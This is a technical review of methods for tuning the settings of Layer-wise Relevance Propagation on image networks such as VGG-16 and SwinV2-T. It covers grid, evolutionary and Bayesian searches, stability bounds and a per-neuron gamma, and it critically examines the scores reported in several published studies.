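The largest published grid for LRP covers all the layers of VGG-13 in four groups. Pahde and colleagues set one γ each for convolutions 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10, and one for the fully connected layers of the classifier. The caption of their heatmap figure gives different ranges that run to a thirteenth convolution, but VGG-13 has only ten. They scored all 2,592 configurations, half of them with canonization, on all five properties, and measured faithfulness by region perturbation with blurring. They do not report how many images they used for the grid.

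The results for each group show each score at a fixed γ, averaged over all 216 combinations of γ values in the other three groups. Robustness depended mainly on γ in the three lowest convolutions, and γ elsewhere had no visible effect. A plausible reason is that relevance passes through these convolutions last. With a small γ, they spread relevance over the pixels as large positive and negative values, which slight noise in the image can rearrange.

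The random logit test, which compares heatmaps for two different classes, was most sensitive to γ in the classifier, where the network combines shared features into separate class scores. Suppose three features stand for fur, stripes and a tricolor coat. They contribute 3, 1 and −1 to the score for "cat" and 3, −1 and 1 to the score for "dog". The cosine similarity between the two sets of relevances is 0.64 under LRP-0, 0.78 with γ = 1, and 0.90 with infinite γ, because the negative contributions that distinguish the classes vanish. This is consistent with the heatmaps of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, which covered objects of other classes when the alpha-beta rule was used in the upper layers. Using the rule only in lower layers reduced noise without this drawback.

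Faithfulness, localization and sparseness each had a different best configuration, and the resulting heatmaps looked different, so a user has to choose which score to tune γ for. High γ in the lowest convolutions appeared to help on all three scores, which Pahde and colleagues attribute to less noise in the heatmaps. However, the best γ for faithfulness in these layers depended strongly on whether the network was canonized.

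The averaged curves can hide interactions between groups. Suppose a smaller grid has two values of γ in the low layers and two in the classifier, with these faithfulness scores:

| | Classifier γ = 0 | Classifier γ = 10 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low layers γ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Low layers γ = 10 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Choosing each setting by its average score gives γ = 10 in the low layers and γ = 0 in the classifier, a combination that scores 0.40. The best configuration has γ = 0 in both and scores 0.50. The average for γ = 0 in the low layers is lower because that value does badly with a classifier setting that nobody would choose. Google recommends comparing the values of one setting after optimizing over the others, which here means comparing the "Best" column. Best scores are more sensitive to lucky results than averages are, so it helps to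 plot both. Pahde and colleagues drew their conclusion about high γ in the low layers while comparing the best and worst configurations, so it does not rest on averages alone.

A completed grid contains every score for every configuration, so a user can later add a condition, such as a maximum similarity between classes, and look up the best configuration that meets it without recomputing anything. The user can also compare the best configuration with its neighbors in the grid. If the neighbors score almost as well, the exact values matter little, but if they score much worse, the best result may be due to noise.

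### A finer grid on two VGG-16 presets

Bermúdez Schettino searched fewer settings in more detail. The thesis starts from the two ready-made composites for VGG-16 and varies two values in each. In the first, it varies γ in layers 1 to 16 and ε in layers 17 to 30. In the second, which lowers γ in steps toward the output, it varies γ separately in layers 11 to 17 and layers 18 to 24. The layer numbers include ReLU and pooling layers, so layers 1 to 16 contain the second through seventh convolutions.

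Each setting took 16 values: zero, and 15 values from 0.0001 to 1, each about 1.9 times the one before. This gives 256 configurations per composite. Bermúdez Schettino scored them on 50 ImageNet photographs of axolotls, a kind of salamander, by pixel flipping with inpainting. The best configurations were:

| Composite | Best in MoRF order | AUC (lower is better) | Best in LRF order | AUC (higher is better) |
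|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ, then ε | γ = 0.27, ε = 1.0 | 243 | γ = 0.14, ε = 1.0 | 629 |
| Decreasing γ | γ = 0.14, then 0.04 | 251 | γ = 0.07, then 0.07 | 605 |

As a control, Bermúdez Schettino also replaced patches in random order. The score stayed constant across the grid, as it should when the order does not depend on the heatmap. This control is worth including in any search, because any variation in the score under random order shows how large a difference between configurations must be to be meaningful.

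The best values of γ for MoRF and LRF order differed, but only by one grid step in every case. The discussion in the thesis places the LRF optimum at γ = 0 and explains that LRF rewards attention to negative contributions, but that optimum does not match the values given with the best heatmaps. With 50 images of a single class and no margins of error, a difference of one grid step is weak evidence that the two orders need different settings.

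The ranges of good values are more informative than the single best settings. In MoRF order, the first composite did well with γ between about 0.1 and 1 and ε between about 0.4 and 1. For the second composite, Bermúdez Schettino ran another search with more closely spaced values near zero. Good results came with γ from 0.05 to 0.3 in the earlier of the two layer groups and from 0.01 to 0.2 in the later one. The best γ values were therefore lower closer to the output, which matches the usual advice.

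For the first composite, the search largely confirmed the preset. The MoRF winner had γ = 0.27, the grid value closest to the preset's 0.25. Only ε changed much, from 0.25 to 1.0. Bermúdez Schettino judged the differences between the winning heatmaps negligible and found them similar to the original preset's heatmap. The first composite beat the second by only 3% in MoRF order and 4% in LRF order.

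These results neither confirm nor contradict the advantage of high γ in the lowest layers of VGG-13. The first composite uses a single γ for six convolutions, so the lowest ones could not get a higher value than the rest. The second keeps γ at 0.5 in layers 2 to 10, which include most of the early convolutions. Testing the VGG-13 result on this network would require a separate γ for the early layers and a range extending beyond 1.

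### When the best value lies at the edge

The best ε in both orders was 1.0, the largest value on the grid, so the true optimum may lie beyond it. The usual remedy, which Google also recommends, is to widen the range and search again. The user can avoid repeating the whole grid by trying ε = 2, 4 and 8 with only the five best values of γ, which adds 15 configurations to the 256. Keeping several values of γ matters because the best one may change as ε grows. If the best ε is then 8, the user extends the range again, and stops when the best ε scores higher than the values on both sides of it or when the score has leveled off.

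Scores should level off as ε grows. When ε is much larger than a neuron's sum $z_k$, the share $z_{jk}/(z_k + \varepsilon)$ is close to $z_{jk}/\varepsilon$. Raising ε further then shrinks all the relevances by the same factor and leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, and pixel flipping depends only on this order. Bermúdez Schettino chose 1 as the upper end of the range because scores changed little above it in exploratory runs.

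A large ε reduces the total relevance that reaches the pixels, and pixel flipping does not measure this loss. The preset multiplies ε by the root mean square of the sums in the layer, so a neuron whose sum equals this root mean square passes back only half its relevance at ε = 1 and 80% at ε = 0.25. If every neuron's sum were this size, about 2% of the relevance would remain after the six convolutions in layers 17 to 30 at ε = 1, and about 26% at ε = 0.25. A user who wants to read relevances as parts of the output should therefore record how much of the total reaches the pixels, and may prefer a smaller ε with nearly the same score.

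Some edges of the grid are natural limits. The rule allows no γ below zero, so if zero scores best, the next step is to try more values just above it. At the upper end, the user can add the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 to the grid as the largest possible γ. This would show whether the low layers of VGG-13 benefit from a γ above 10, although the single-neuron example suggests that little would change.

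### What a grid costs

The number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of settings. A fifth group of layers would have increased the VGG-13 grid from 2,592 to 15,552 configurations. *Optimized Methods for Explanation Generation and Analysis* (2025), which introduces the tool *o-MEGA*, gives the example of five settings with ten values each, requiring 100,000 evaluations.

Scoring takes nearly all of the time, while LRP takes just over 1%. Bermúdez Schettino reports 4 seconds for running the network, 4 seconds for LRP and 5 minutes for pixel flipping, all on a cluster with A100 graphics processors. It is unclear from the thesis whether these times are for one image or for the batch of 50. If they are for the batch, a grid of 256 configurations takes about 22 hours, including 17 minutes for LRP. If they are for one image, the grid takes about 46 days without parallel computing.

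Making LRP faster would therefore save very little time. For example, configurations with the same γ in the classifier share the first part of the backward pass, those that also have the same γ in the highest convolutions share the next part, and so on toward the input. A program could compute each shared part once and reuse it. If the four groups in the VGG-13 grid take equally long, this would cut LRP's computation by about 70%, but with these timings the whole search would take only 1% less time.

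Using a faster score saves much more time. Inpainting is among the slowest steps in the thesis. Blurring or a constant color takes less time, though the choice of replacement can change the ranking. Replacing more patches per step also reduces the number of network runs. Localization and sparseness need only the heatmap, so they add almost no time to LRP. Average sensitivity needs a new heatmap for each noisy copy of the image, which is still fast compared with five minutes of pixel flipping.

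Another way to save time is to score the whole grid on a few images and only the best configurations on many. Scoring 1,296 configurations on 500 images takes 648,000 evaluations. Scoring them all on 50 images and the best 20 on another 500 takes 74,800, about 12% as many. The second round also partly corrects for configurations that scored well by chance in the first. The best configuration may do badly on the first 50 images and be dropped, so the shortlist should be longer when the scores are close.

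A grid also repeats work when only some of the settings matter. On VGG-13, robustness depended almost entirely on γ in the lowest convolutions, so for each version of the network, the grid measured nearly the same six robustness values 216 times each. If the user instead draws 1,296 configurations at random from the continuous range, each one tests a different γ in those layers. For exploration, Google recommends quasi-random search, which spreads the points more evenly than pure chance does. However, no two configurations then differ in only one setting, so the effect of a single γ is harder to read from the results.

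Other methods use the scores so far to decide which configuration to try next. *o-MEGA* relies on Optuna, a library that does this and can also stop unpromising trials early. According to the paper, such a search often finds a nearly optimal configuration with at most a tenth of the evaluations a grid needs. For the example with five settings, that would still mean up to 10,000 evaluations, or about 35 days at five minutes each.

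## Evolutionary search over every layer

VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so a grid with a separate setting for each would contain 65,536 configurations even with two values per layer. Grouping the layers makes the grid smaller but excludes every configuration in which layers in the same group have different values. The evolutionary search by Zhang and colleagues tried at most 30,000 configurations of VGG-16 and could give each layer any value in a continuous range.

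### How CMA-ES works

The algorithm is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It draws configurations at random from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward those that scored best. For VGG-16, a configuration $x$ is a list of 16 numbers. The distribution has a mean $m$, a covariance matrix $C$ that sets its shape, and a step size $\sigma$ that sets its overall width. As Hansen (2016) explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, each round begins by drawing $\lambda$ configurations:

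$$x_k = m + \sigma y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

The program scores all of them and ranks them. The new mean is a weighted average of the best $\mu$, often about half, with larger weights $w_i$ for higher ranks:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, x_i$$

Suppose a search tunes α in two layers, starting from a mean of (2, 2) with $\sigma = 1$ and no correlation between the layers. It draws six configurations, and the best three are (1.2, 2.6), (1.5, 2.9) and (1.8, 2.0). Weighting these by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 gives a new mean of (1.4, 2.6).

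The covariance matrix then changes to make similar steps more likely. In simplified form, with a learning rate $c$ between 0 and 1, the update is:

$$C_{\text{new}} = (1-c)\,C + c \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_i y_i^{\mathsf{T}}$$

In the example, the three steps from the old mean are (−0.8, 0.6), (−0.5, 0.9) and (−0.2, 0). With $c = 0.5$, the two values have a correlation of about −0.27, so the next draws tend to combine a lower α in one layer with a higher α in the other. For 16 layers, the matrix contains 120 covariances between pairs of layers, which lets the search follow interactions that tuning one layer at a time would miss.

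The update measures steps from the old mean because measuring them from the new mean would narrow the distribution in the direction in which the scores were improving, and the search could stall. In the first layer, the best three configurations have a variance of 0.41 when measured from the old mean, but would have a variance of 0.05 when measured from the new one.

Finally, the step size grows if the mean has moved in similar directions over several rounds and shrinks if its moves have canceled out. Hansen notes that this keeps the distribution from collapsing too early but does not prevent the search from ending in a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score. Using larger populations or repeating the search from other starting points helps.

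CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't affect the result, but the scale of the settings does. For a setting with a fixed range, Hansen suggests an initial step size of 0.3 times the width of that range, and recommends rescaling settings whose ranges differ by several orders of magnitude. For the same reason, it is better to search over the logarithm of ε than over ε itself. Drawing ε evenly between 0 and 1 would put only one value in a hundred below 0.01. If ε runs from 0.000001 to 1, its base-10 logarithm has a range of 6, which gives an initial step size of 1.8.

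### Searching on two scores at once

A user who cares about two scores can combine them into a weighted average. *o-MEGA* does this for models that match social media posts to fact-checked claims. When faithfulness and agreement with human annotations had equal weight, the best method was occlusion, which hides parts of the text and observes how the output changes. It scored 0.963 for faithfulness and 0.675 for agreement, an average of 0.819, while a version of LRP averaged 0.641. The result depends on the weights, which the user must choose before knowing how much raising one score lowers the other.

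The alternative is to look for the Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on one score without losing on the other. Here are four made-up configurations:

| Configuration | Faithfulness | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.75 |

B is better than C on both scores, so C drops out and the front consists of A, B and D. Moving from B to D raises sparseness by 0.05 but lowers faithfulness by 0.15, and moving from B to A raises faithfulness by 0.05 but lowers sparseness by 0.10. B is at the bend of the front, so it is a natural compromise. Zhang and colleagues found their front with a version of CMA-ES that optimizes several scores at once, and they also used the front's curvature to pick their most balanced configuration.

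### What the search found on VGG-16

Zhang and colleagues call their method EVO-LRP. In its main version, each search used a single rule for the whole network and tuned one value per layer. This value was α (at least 1, with no upper limit) for the alpha-beta rule and ε (between 0 and 1) for LRP-ε. Each search drew 100 configurations per round for up to 300 rounds and scored them on a random batch of 64 ImageNet images, or up to 1.92 million heatmaps in total.

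A search this large needs a fast score. At the five minutes that Bermúdez Schettino reports for pixel flipping, 30,000 configurations would take more than 100 days. Zhang and colleagues used faithfulness correlation, sparseness and average sensitivity, and report that all their experiments can run on a single graphics processor. These are their results for the two tuned rules and four untuned methods:

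| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, tuned | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| LRP-ε, tuned | 0.058 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| GradCAM | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.070 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

GradCAM produces coarse heatmaps from the last convolutional layer. The tuned alpha-beta rule beat all four untuned methods on sparseness and sensitivity. It lost on faithfulness to LIME, whose score varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 2.07.

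The three scores in the top row seem to come from three separate searches, so they may belong to three different configurations. The searches on pairs of scores suggest that a single configuration could do nearly as well. The configuration chosen for faithfulness and sparseness scored 1.44 and 0.672, and the one chosen for faithfulness and sensitivity scored 1.44 and 0.273. The paired scores barely conflicted, so adding a second score hardly restricted the choice. A second score that conflicts with faithfulness would rule out more configurations.

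Zhang and colleagues also searched over composites, but these searches did not consistently beat the uniform rule, and the paper gives no scores for them. This is weak evidence against composites, because three rules and 16 layers already allow 43 million assignments before any values are set, and a normal distribution is poorly suited to choosing between separate options. A uniform configuration is a special case of a composite, so if the values were also free, the best composite must score at least as high as the best uniform configuration, and a search that ends with a lower score has failed to find it.

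### Scores outside their possible range

Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. The alpha-beta score of 1.46 and the LIME score of 2.24 must therefore come from a different calculation. The program may have computed a covariance, which, unlike a correlation, depends on the scale of the heatmap. Suppose three sets of pixels have relevances of 1, 2 and 3, and removing them lowers the output by 1, 3 and 2. The correlation is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.33. If every relevance is ten times larger, the correlation is still 0.5, but the covariance is 3.3.

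Such an error would matter most for the alpha-beta rule, because relevance can grow from layer to layer when β is above zero. The search could then have raised the score by raising α, without making the heatmap more faithful. If the error multiplied every score by the same number, CMA-ES would still have found the right configuration, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. The reported values aren't enough to tell which of these happened. The search did increase some quantity, but the values don't show that faithfulness improved 17-fold over LRP-0, and they can't be compared with the values between 0.03 and 0.09 that Pahde and colleagues measured on the same architecture.

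Even when the calculation is correct, taking the absolute value gives a heatmap with every sign reversed the same score as the original. A search could therefore select a heatmap that marks evidence for the class as evidence against it.

The sparseness formula in the paper divides the sum of the absolute relevances by the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives 2 for four pixels with equal relevance and 1 when only one of the four has any relevance, so the result falls as heatmaps become sparser. Hansen uses the square of the same ratio to measure the opposite, how evenly CMA-ES spreads its weights over the selected configurations. The ratio also can't be below 1, but all the reported values are between 0.24 and 0.73. These values would fit the Gini index, and the heatmaps tuned for sparseness do concentrate on the outlines of objects. The most likely explanation is a misprint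 in the formula, in which case the sparseness results are still valid.

LRP-0's sensitivity of 1.16 is also outside the range of 0 to 1 that Zhang and colleagues state. Their formula has no upper limit because it measures the distance between two heatmaps without correcting for scale. If they first scaled each heatmap to length 1, the distance could be as high as 2, two unrelated heatmaps would typically be about 1.4 apart, and only the stated range would be wrong. Without such scaling, the comparison between methods would partly reflect how large their relevance values are. The paper does not mention scaling, so the ranking on sensitivity is less certain than the one on sparseness.

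### The tuned rule that did worse than LRP-0

Tuned LRP-ε scored 0.058 on faithfulness, while untuned LRP-0 scored 0.086. The search allowed values of ε arbitrarily close to zero, which would have nearly reproduced LRP-0, so a search that maximizes faithfulness should have ended at about 0.086 or higher. The standard deviation between images was only about 0.01 for both methods, so chance cannot explain a gap of 0.028 on any reasonably large set of images.

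Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains for LRP-ε to the rule's stability, since its heatmaps look similar whichever score the search optimizes. Stability could explain a score equal to that of LRP-0 but not a lower one. The search may have failed to reach very small values of ε in all 16 layers, which is plausible if it used the plain scale with the reported step size of 0.5. Or the two scores may not be comparable, perhaps because LRP-0 came from Captum, a public library of explanation methods, while LRP-ε came from separate code.

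Either explanation also casts some doubt on the alpha-beta results. If the search can miss a good configuration, the alpha-beta rule may be able to do better than 1.46, and the reported gain would be too small. If the two programs compute different things, part of the gain over LRP-0 may not be real. To check for both problems, a user can score LRP-0 and a few presets with the same code and images as the search, and treat any tuned result that scores below them as a failed search.

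### Missing comparisons

The only untuned LRP configuration in the comparison is LRP-0, which practitioners already knew to be noisy in deep networks. The paper has no scores for the alpha-beta rule with α fixed at 1 or 2, or for a standard composite. The improvement over LRP-0 could therefore come mostly from changing the rule, and tuning the 16 values may have added little. This doesn't undermine the scores, but it leaves open whether the evolutionary search was worth running.

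The measured benefit of tuning LRP can depend heavily on the baseline. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tuned LRP for a different goal, finding parts of a network that can be removed. They computed the relevance of each convolution filter, removed the least relevant filters in steps, and used the average remaining accuracy as the score. On VGG-16 with three ImageNet classes, the tuned configuration scored 0.61, compared with 0.43 for Integrated Gradients and 0.58 for both an existing LRP composite and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 in every layer. On ResNet-50, the tuned configuration scored 0.01 higher than the composite.

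Their appendix describes this composite as using the alpha-beta rule in the fully connected layers and LRP-ε in the rest. This is the reverse of the usual arrangement, so the composite may not be the standard preset. For the attention heads of a vision transformer, using LRP-ε in every layer matched the tuned configuration at 0.85. A good pruning score also doesn't guarantee a good heatmap, since LRP-ε ranks filters well but can give noisy heatmaps.

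Zhang and colleagues also did not score whether the heatmap depends on the class. Pahde and colleagues had found that, on this architecture, it does not depend on the class at all when α = 1 in every layer. The three scores in the search would not penalize such a configuration, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the tuned values of α, so readers can't tell how close the search came to it.

The class-specific heatmaps in the paper do not settle the matter, because Zhang and colleagues produced them by subtracting the average heatmap over all classes, which removes whatever the classes share. A pixel on a wine bottle might have a relevance of 5.1 for "wine bottle" and 4.9 for "French loaf". If these were the only two classes, subtracting their average of 5 would leave 0.1 and −0.1, so two nearly identical heatmaps would look like opposites. The differences are real, but the images do not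 show how small they are compared with the original relevances.

To produce the heatmap they present as their best result, Zhang and colleagues took the heatmaps from the configurations tuned for faithfulness, sparseness and sensitivity, subtracted the average over classes from each, added the three results and clipped the most extreme 1% of values at either end. They describe the combined heatmap as sharper and less noisy than the others but never scored it. The scores of the separate configurations do not apply to it, because adding heatmaps and subtracting an average can change how the pixels rank by relevance. The visual comparison also favors EVO-LRP, since the paper describes no such subtraction for the baselines.

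### Bayesian and gradient-based searches

Like CMA-ES, Bayesian optimization is an alternative to a grid. It builds a statistical model of the scores so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. *CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2016) reports that Bayesian methods often do best when the number of evaluations is below about ten times the number of settings, and that CMA-ES tends to do better with more. This threshold is about 40 evaluations for four groups of layers and 160 for 16 layers, both far below EVO-LRP's limit of 30,000. The rule of thumb comes from tuning neural network training, so it is only a rough guide for LRP.

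The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a common Bayesian method, divides the configurations tried so far into a good group and the rest, then prefers values that are common in the good group and rare in the other. In one test with *o-MEGA*, TPE needed 14 trials to find the same best method as a brute-force search of 35. That test had too few options to show much about how TPE would handle 16 continuous values.

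TPE can also choose between discrete options, such as propagation rules, which CMA-ES handles poorly. Hatefi and colleagues used grid and Bayesian searches to choose a rule for each of four groups of layers. They decided against treating every layer separately because of the computation required. They kept ε at 0.000001 and did not tune γ. A user could first choose rules for a few groups this way, then tune the values in each layer with CMA-ES, starting from the best configuration found.

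*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) applies TPE to a different kind of score. Its images are artificial, so the correct location of the relevance is known, and the search minimizes the distance between the heatmap and that location. The study tuned methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients but not LRP, although the same procedure would work for LRP. In one test, two edge detectors that ignore the network matched or outperformed the best tuned method because the shapes in the images had sharp outlines. This is a reason for caution about Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the outlines in EVO-LRP's sparse heatmaps may show that the network recognizes objects by their contours.

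All these searches use only the scores of the configurations they try. A gradient-based search would also compute how each score changes with each setting, and could then adjust all 16 values at once. Zhang and colleagues chose CMA-ES partly because they consider their scores non-differentiable with respect to the LRP settings. However, the three scores they used, faithfulness correlation, the Gini index and average sensitivity, are smooth functions of relevance almost everywhere, and the relevance of each pixel changes smoothly with α and ε. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels, so the drops in output don't depend on the heatmap. Pixel flipping, by contrast, depends only on the order of the pixels and changes in jumps. A gradient-based search may therefore find good values for these three scores with far fewer evaluations, although it can also end in a local optimum.

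The EVO-LRP paper does not link to any code of its own, but the CMA-ES packages it uses are public. Hatefi and colleagues released their code for tuning LRP, and the code for *o-MEGA* is also public.

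## Moving tuned values to another network, and setting gamma from the activations

The published values of γ suggest that reusing tuned values on another network is risky, even though it would avoid repeating either kind of search, which can take hours or days. On VGG-16, the best values lay roughly between 0.05 and 1. For the transformer SwinV2-T, Binder and colleagues show heatmaps of a tricycle in which γ = 10 is too low and γ = 1000 is suitable.

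Their evidence that too low a γ makes heatmaps less faithful on newer networks comes from MoRF curves averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The curves also show that too high a β has the same effect. They compare values the researchers considered suitable with extreme ones, so they do not show which value is best.

### How a moderate γ can divide by zero

Inputs to a transformer layer can be negative, so Binder and colleagues apply γ to positive contributions instead of positive weights. Take a neuron whose positive contributions add up to 3 and whose negative ones add up to −30. The rule multiplies the positive ones by 1 + γ, which makes the denominator 3(1 + γ) − 30. The last two columns show what each group of inputs receives, as a multiple of the neuron's relevance:

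| γ | Denominator | Positive inputs | Negative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −27 | −0.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | −24 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 | −3 | −9 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 10 | 3 | 11 | −10 |
| 100 | 273 | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| 1000 | 2,973 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

The rule is stable at γ = 1000, but at γ = 10 this neuron passes on 21 times its relevance in positive and negative parts that nearly cancel. A few such neurons can dominate a heatmap.

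$P$ is the sum of the positive contributions and $N$ is the size of the negative sum. The denominator is zero when $N/P = 1 + \gamma$, so every γ fails for some neurons. With γ = 0.05, the affected neurons have contributions that nearly cancel. Their outputs are close to zero, so they usually receive little relevance. With γ = 10, the affected neurons have $N = 11P$, and their large negative outputs can carry a lot of relevance. This may be why γ = 10 does badly on SwinV2-T even though it is far above the values that work on VGG-16. With γ = 1000, only neurons with $N/P$ near 1,001 are affected, and these are probably rare.

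VGG-16 mostly avoids the problem because a ReLU follows every convolution. A neuron with a negative sum therefore outputs zero and receives no relevance to pass back. An active neuron without a bias has $P > N$, so its denominator is positive at γ = 0 and grows with γ.

A bias can create an exception. With a bias of 28, the example neuron is active, with an output of 1. The formula in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a software package for LRP, includes the bias in the denominator and multiplies it by 1 + γ if it is positive. The denominator is then 31(1 + γ) − 30, which is never zero. Code that ignores the bias during the backward pass still divides by zero at γ = 9.

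Newer networks have many layers without a ReLU directly after them. In ResNet-50, each block adds the output of its last convolution to a shortcut connection before applying the ReLU. EfficientNetV2-S has similar convolutions, and many linear layers in SwinV2-T feed sums or the attention mechanism, which mixes information from different parts of the image. A neuron with a sum of −27 can pass that value on in any of these layers and receive relevance for it. This explanation follows from the formulas, and a user can check it on a particular network by running a few dozen images and counting the neurons that have substantial relevance and a denominator close to zero.

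### A condition that keeps the denominator away from zero

Binder and colleagues give a condition that rules out such denominators. For every neuron $k$ that has any positive contributions, γ must satisfy:

$$\gamma > \max\left(1,\; (N_k/P_k)^2\right)$$

The neuron in the example has a ratio of 10, so γ must exceed 100, well above the critical value of 9. The condition has to hold for every neuron in every layer, so a single γ must be large enough for the neuron with the largest ratio. A γ of 10 allows ratios up to about 3.2, and a γ of 1000 allows ratios up to about 32.

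Under this condition, they proved bounds on the total positive relevance $R^+$ and total negative relevance $R^-$ after $t$ layers, starting from a relevance of 1:

$$R^+ \le 2^{t-1}\,\frac{1+\gamma}{1+\gamma-\sqrt{\gamma}}\; b^{\,t-1}, \qquad R^- \ge -\,2^{t-1}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\gamma}-1}\; b^{\,t-1}$$

Here $b$ is the larger of the two fractions, which is the first one when γ is at least 4. For the alpha-beta rule, the bound given earlier is on positive relevance, and the bound on negative relevance is $-2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$.

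The factor $2^{t-1}$ makes these bounds loose. As γ goes to infinity, the bound on positive relevance after ten layers tends to 512, although the limiting rule never produces more than 1. A simpler argument gives tighter bounds. If a neuron passes back a positive share $p$ and a negative share $-n$, then $p - n = 1$, so the total absolute relevance grows by a factor of at most $1 + 2n$ per layer. Under the condition with γ = 1000, $n$ is below 0.033. After ten layers the total absolute relevance is at most 1.88, and because the signed total is still 1, the positive part is at most 1.44.

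| Setting, ten layers | Published bound, positive | Published bound, negative | Tighter bound, positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 524,288 | −262,144 | 29,525 |
| γ = 10 | 15,181 | −5,003 | 186 |
| γ = 100 | 1,452 | −145 | 4.1 |
| γ = 1000 | 706 | −22 | 1.4 |

Binder and colleagues derived the bounds to study averages of heatmaps over altered copies of an image. By a standard inequality, the number of copies needed to guarantee a given precision grows with the square of the range of possible values. The bounds for γ do not apply to a network that violates the condition. According to the 2025 version of the paper, nobody checked this condition in the experiments.

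### Setting γ separately for each neuron

A single γ large enough for the most extreme neuron is larger than most others need. The version of the paper that Binder and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in June 2026 therefore includes a "lifted" γ. The user sets a minimum γ, and the program raises it only where the condition requires:

$$\gamma_k = \max\left(\gamma,\; (N_k/P_k)^2\right)$$

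With a minimum γ of 10, the neuron with ratio 10 gets γ = 100, while a neuron with ratio 2 stays at γ = 10. At this minimum, no neuron can pass back more than 1.4 times its relevance to its positive inputs, and at a minimum of 5 the limit is 1.6 times. The program recomputes the ratios for every image.

Binder and colleagues compared lifted γ with the plain rule on a faithfulness score that tests randomly chosen regions, where higher is better:

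| Network | Plain, γ = 5 | Plain, γ = 100 | Lifted, minimum 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| SwinV2-T | below 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The differences are statistically significant (p < 0.00003). Binder and colleagues caution that the score gives more weight to regions with little relevance, because most randomly chosen regions have little. The comparison also omits plain γ = 1000, the setting they called suitable for SwinV2-T, so lifting may be no better than a well-chosen single value.

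Their stability test does include γ = 1000. For each of 1,000 images, they averaged the heatmaps of 25 altered copies, did the same with 25 other copies, and measured how far apart the two averages were after scaling both to the same length. They then divided the median distance for plain gradients by the median distance for LRP. A ratio above 1 means that LRP was more stable than the gradient:

| Network | Alteration | Plain, γ = 1000 | Lifted, minimum 1000 |
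|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | noise | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | color | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | noise | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | color | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| SwinV2-T | noise | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| SwinV2-T | color | 0.2 | 3.5 |

On SwinV2-T with noise, the plain rule's averages were about five times as far apart as the gradient's, while the lifted rule's were half as far apart. So some neurons' denominators probably still come close to zero at γ = 1000, even on a network where the resulting heatmap can look good.

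The size of the benefit is uncertain because the plain rule's results differed greatly between versions of the paper. Without scaling, the ratio for EfficientNetV2-S with noise was 2,217.5 in the 2025 version and 0.9 in the CVPR version.

Lifting also has a weakness that no stability test can detect. Suppose the neuron with contributions of 3 and −30 has a relevance of 27 because its negative output supports the class. The inputs that contributed −30 caused that support, and LRP-0 assigns them 30 and the positive inputs −3. With γ = 1000, the rule is stable but assigns about 27.3 to the positive inputs, which weakened the support, and about −0.3 to the negative inputs.

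### A different γ rule for transformers

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use a γ rule that avoids this error. If a neuron's output is positive, γ raises its positive contributions as usual. If the output is negative, γ raises the negative ones:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^+}{z_k + \gamma \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+}\,R_k & \text{if } z_k > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^-}{z_k + \gamma \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-}\,R_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

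For the neuron in the example, the denominator is −27 − 30γ, which is never zero. At γ = 0.25, the negative inputs get 1.09 times the neuron's relevance and the positive inputs get −0.09 times. As γ grows, the negative inputs approach getting all of the relevance, whereas under the plain rule the positive inputs do. If there is no bias, neither group can get more than $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$ times the neuron's relevance, which is 5 times for γ = 0.25 and 21 times for γ = 0.05.

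A value of γ can therefore mean different things in different software. The documentation of Zennit, a Python library for LRP, describes its γ rule as a generalized version that raises positive or negative parts. Julia-XAI's *API Reference* lists a separate generalized rule for layers with a leaky ReLU, an activation function that lets scaled-down negative values through. All of these rules, including Julia-XAI's standard one, have a default γ of 0.25. They should give similar results on a plain ReLU network, but a user who copies γ from one program to another for a transformer may be using a different formula.

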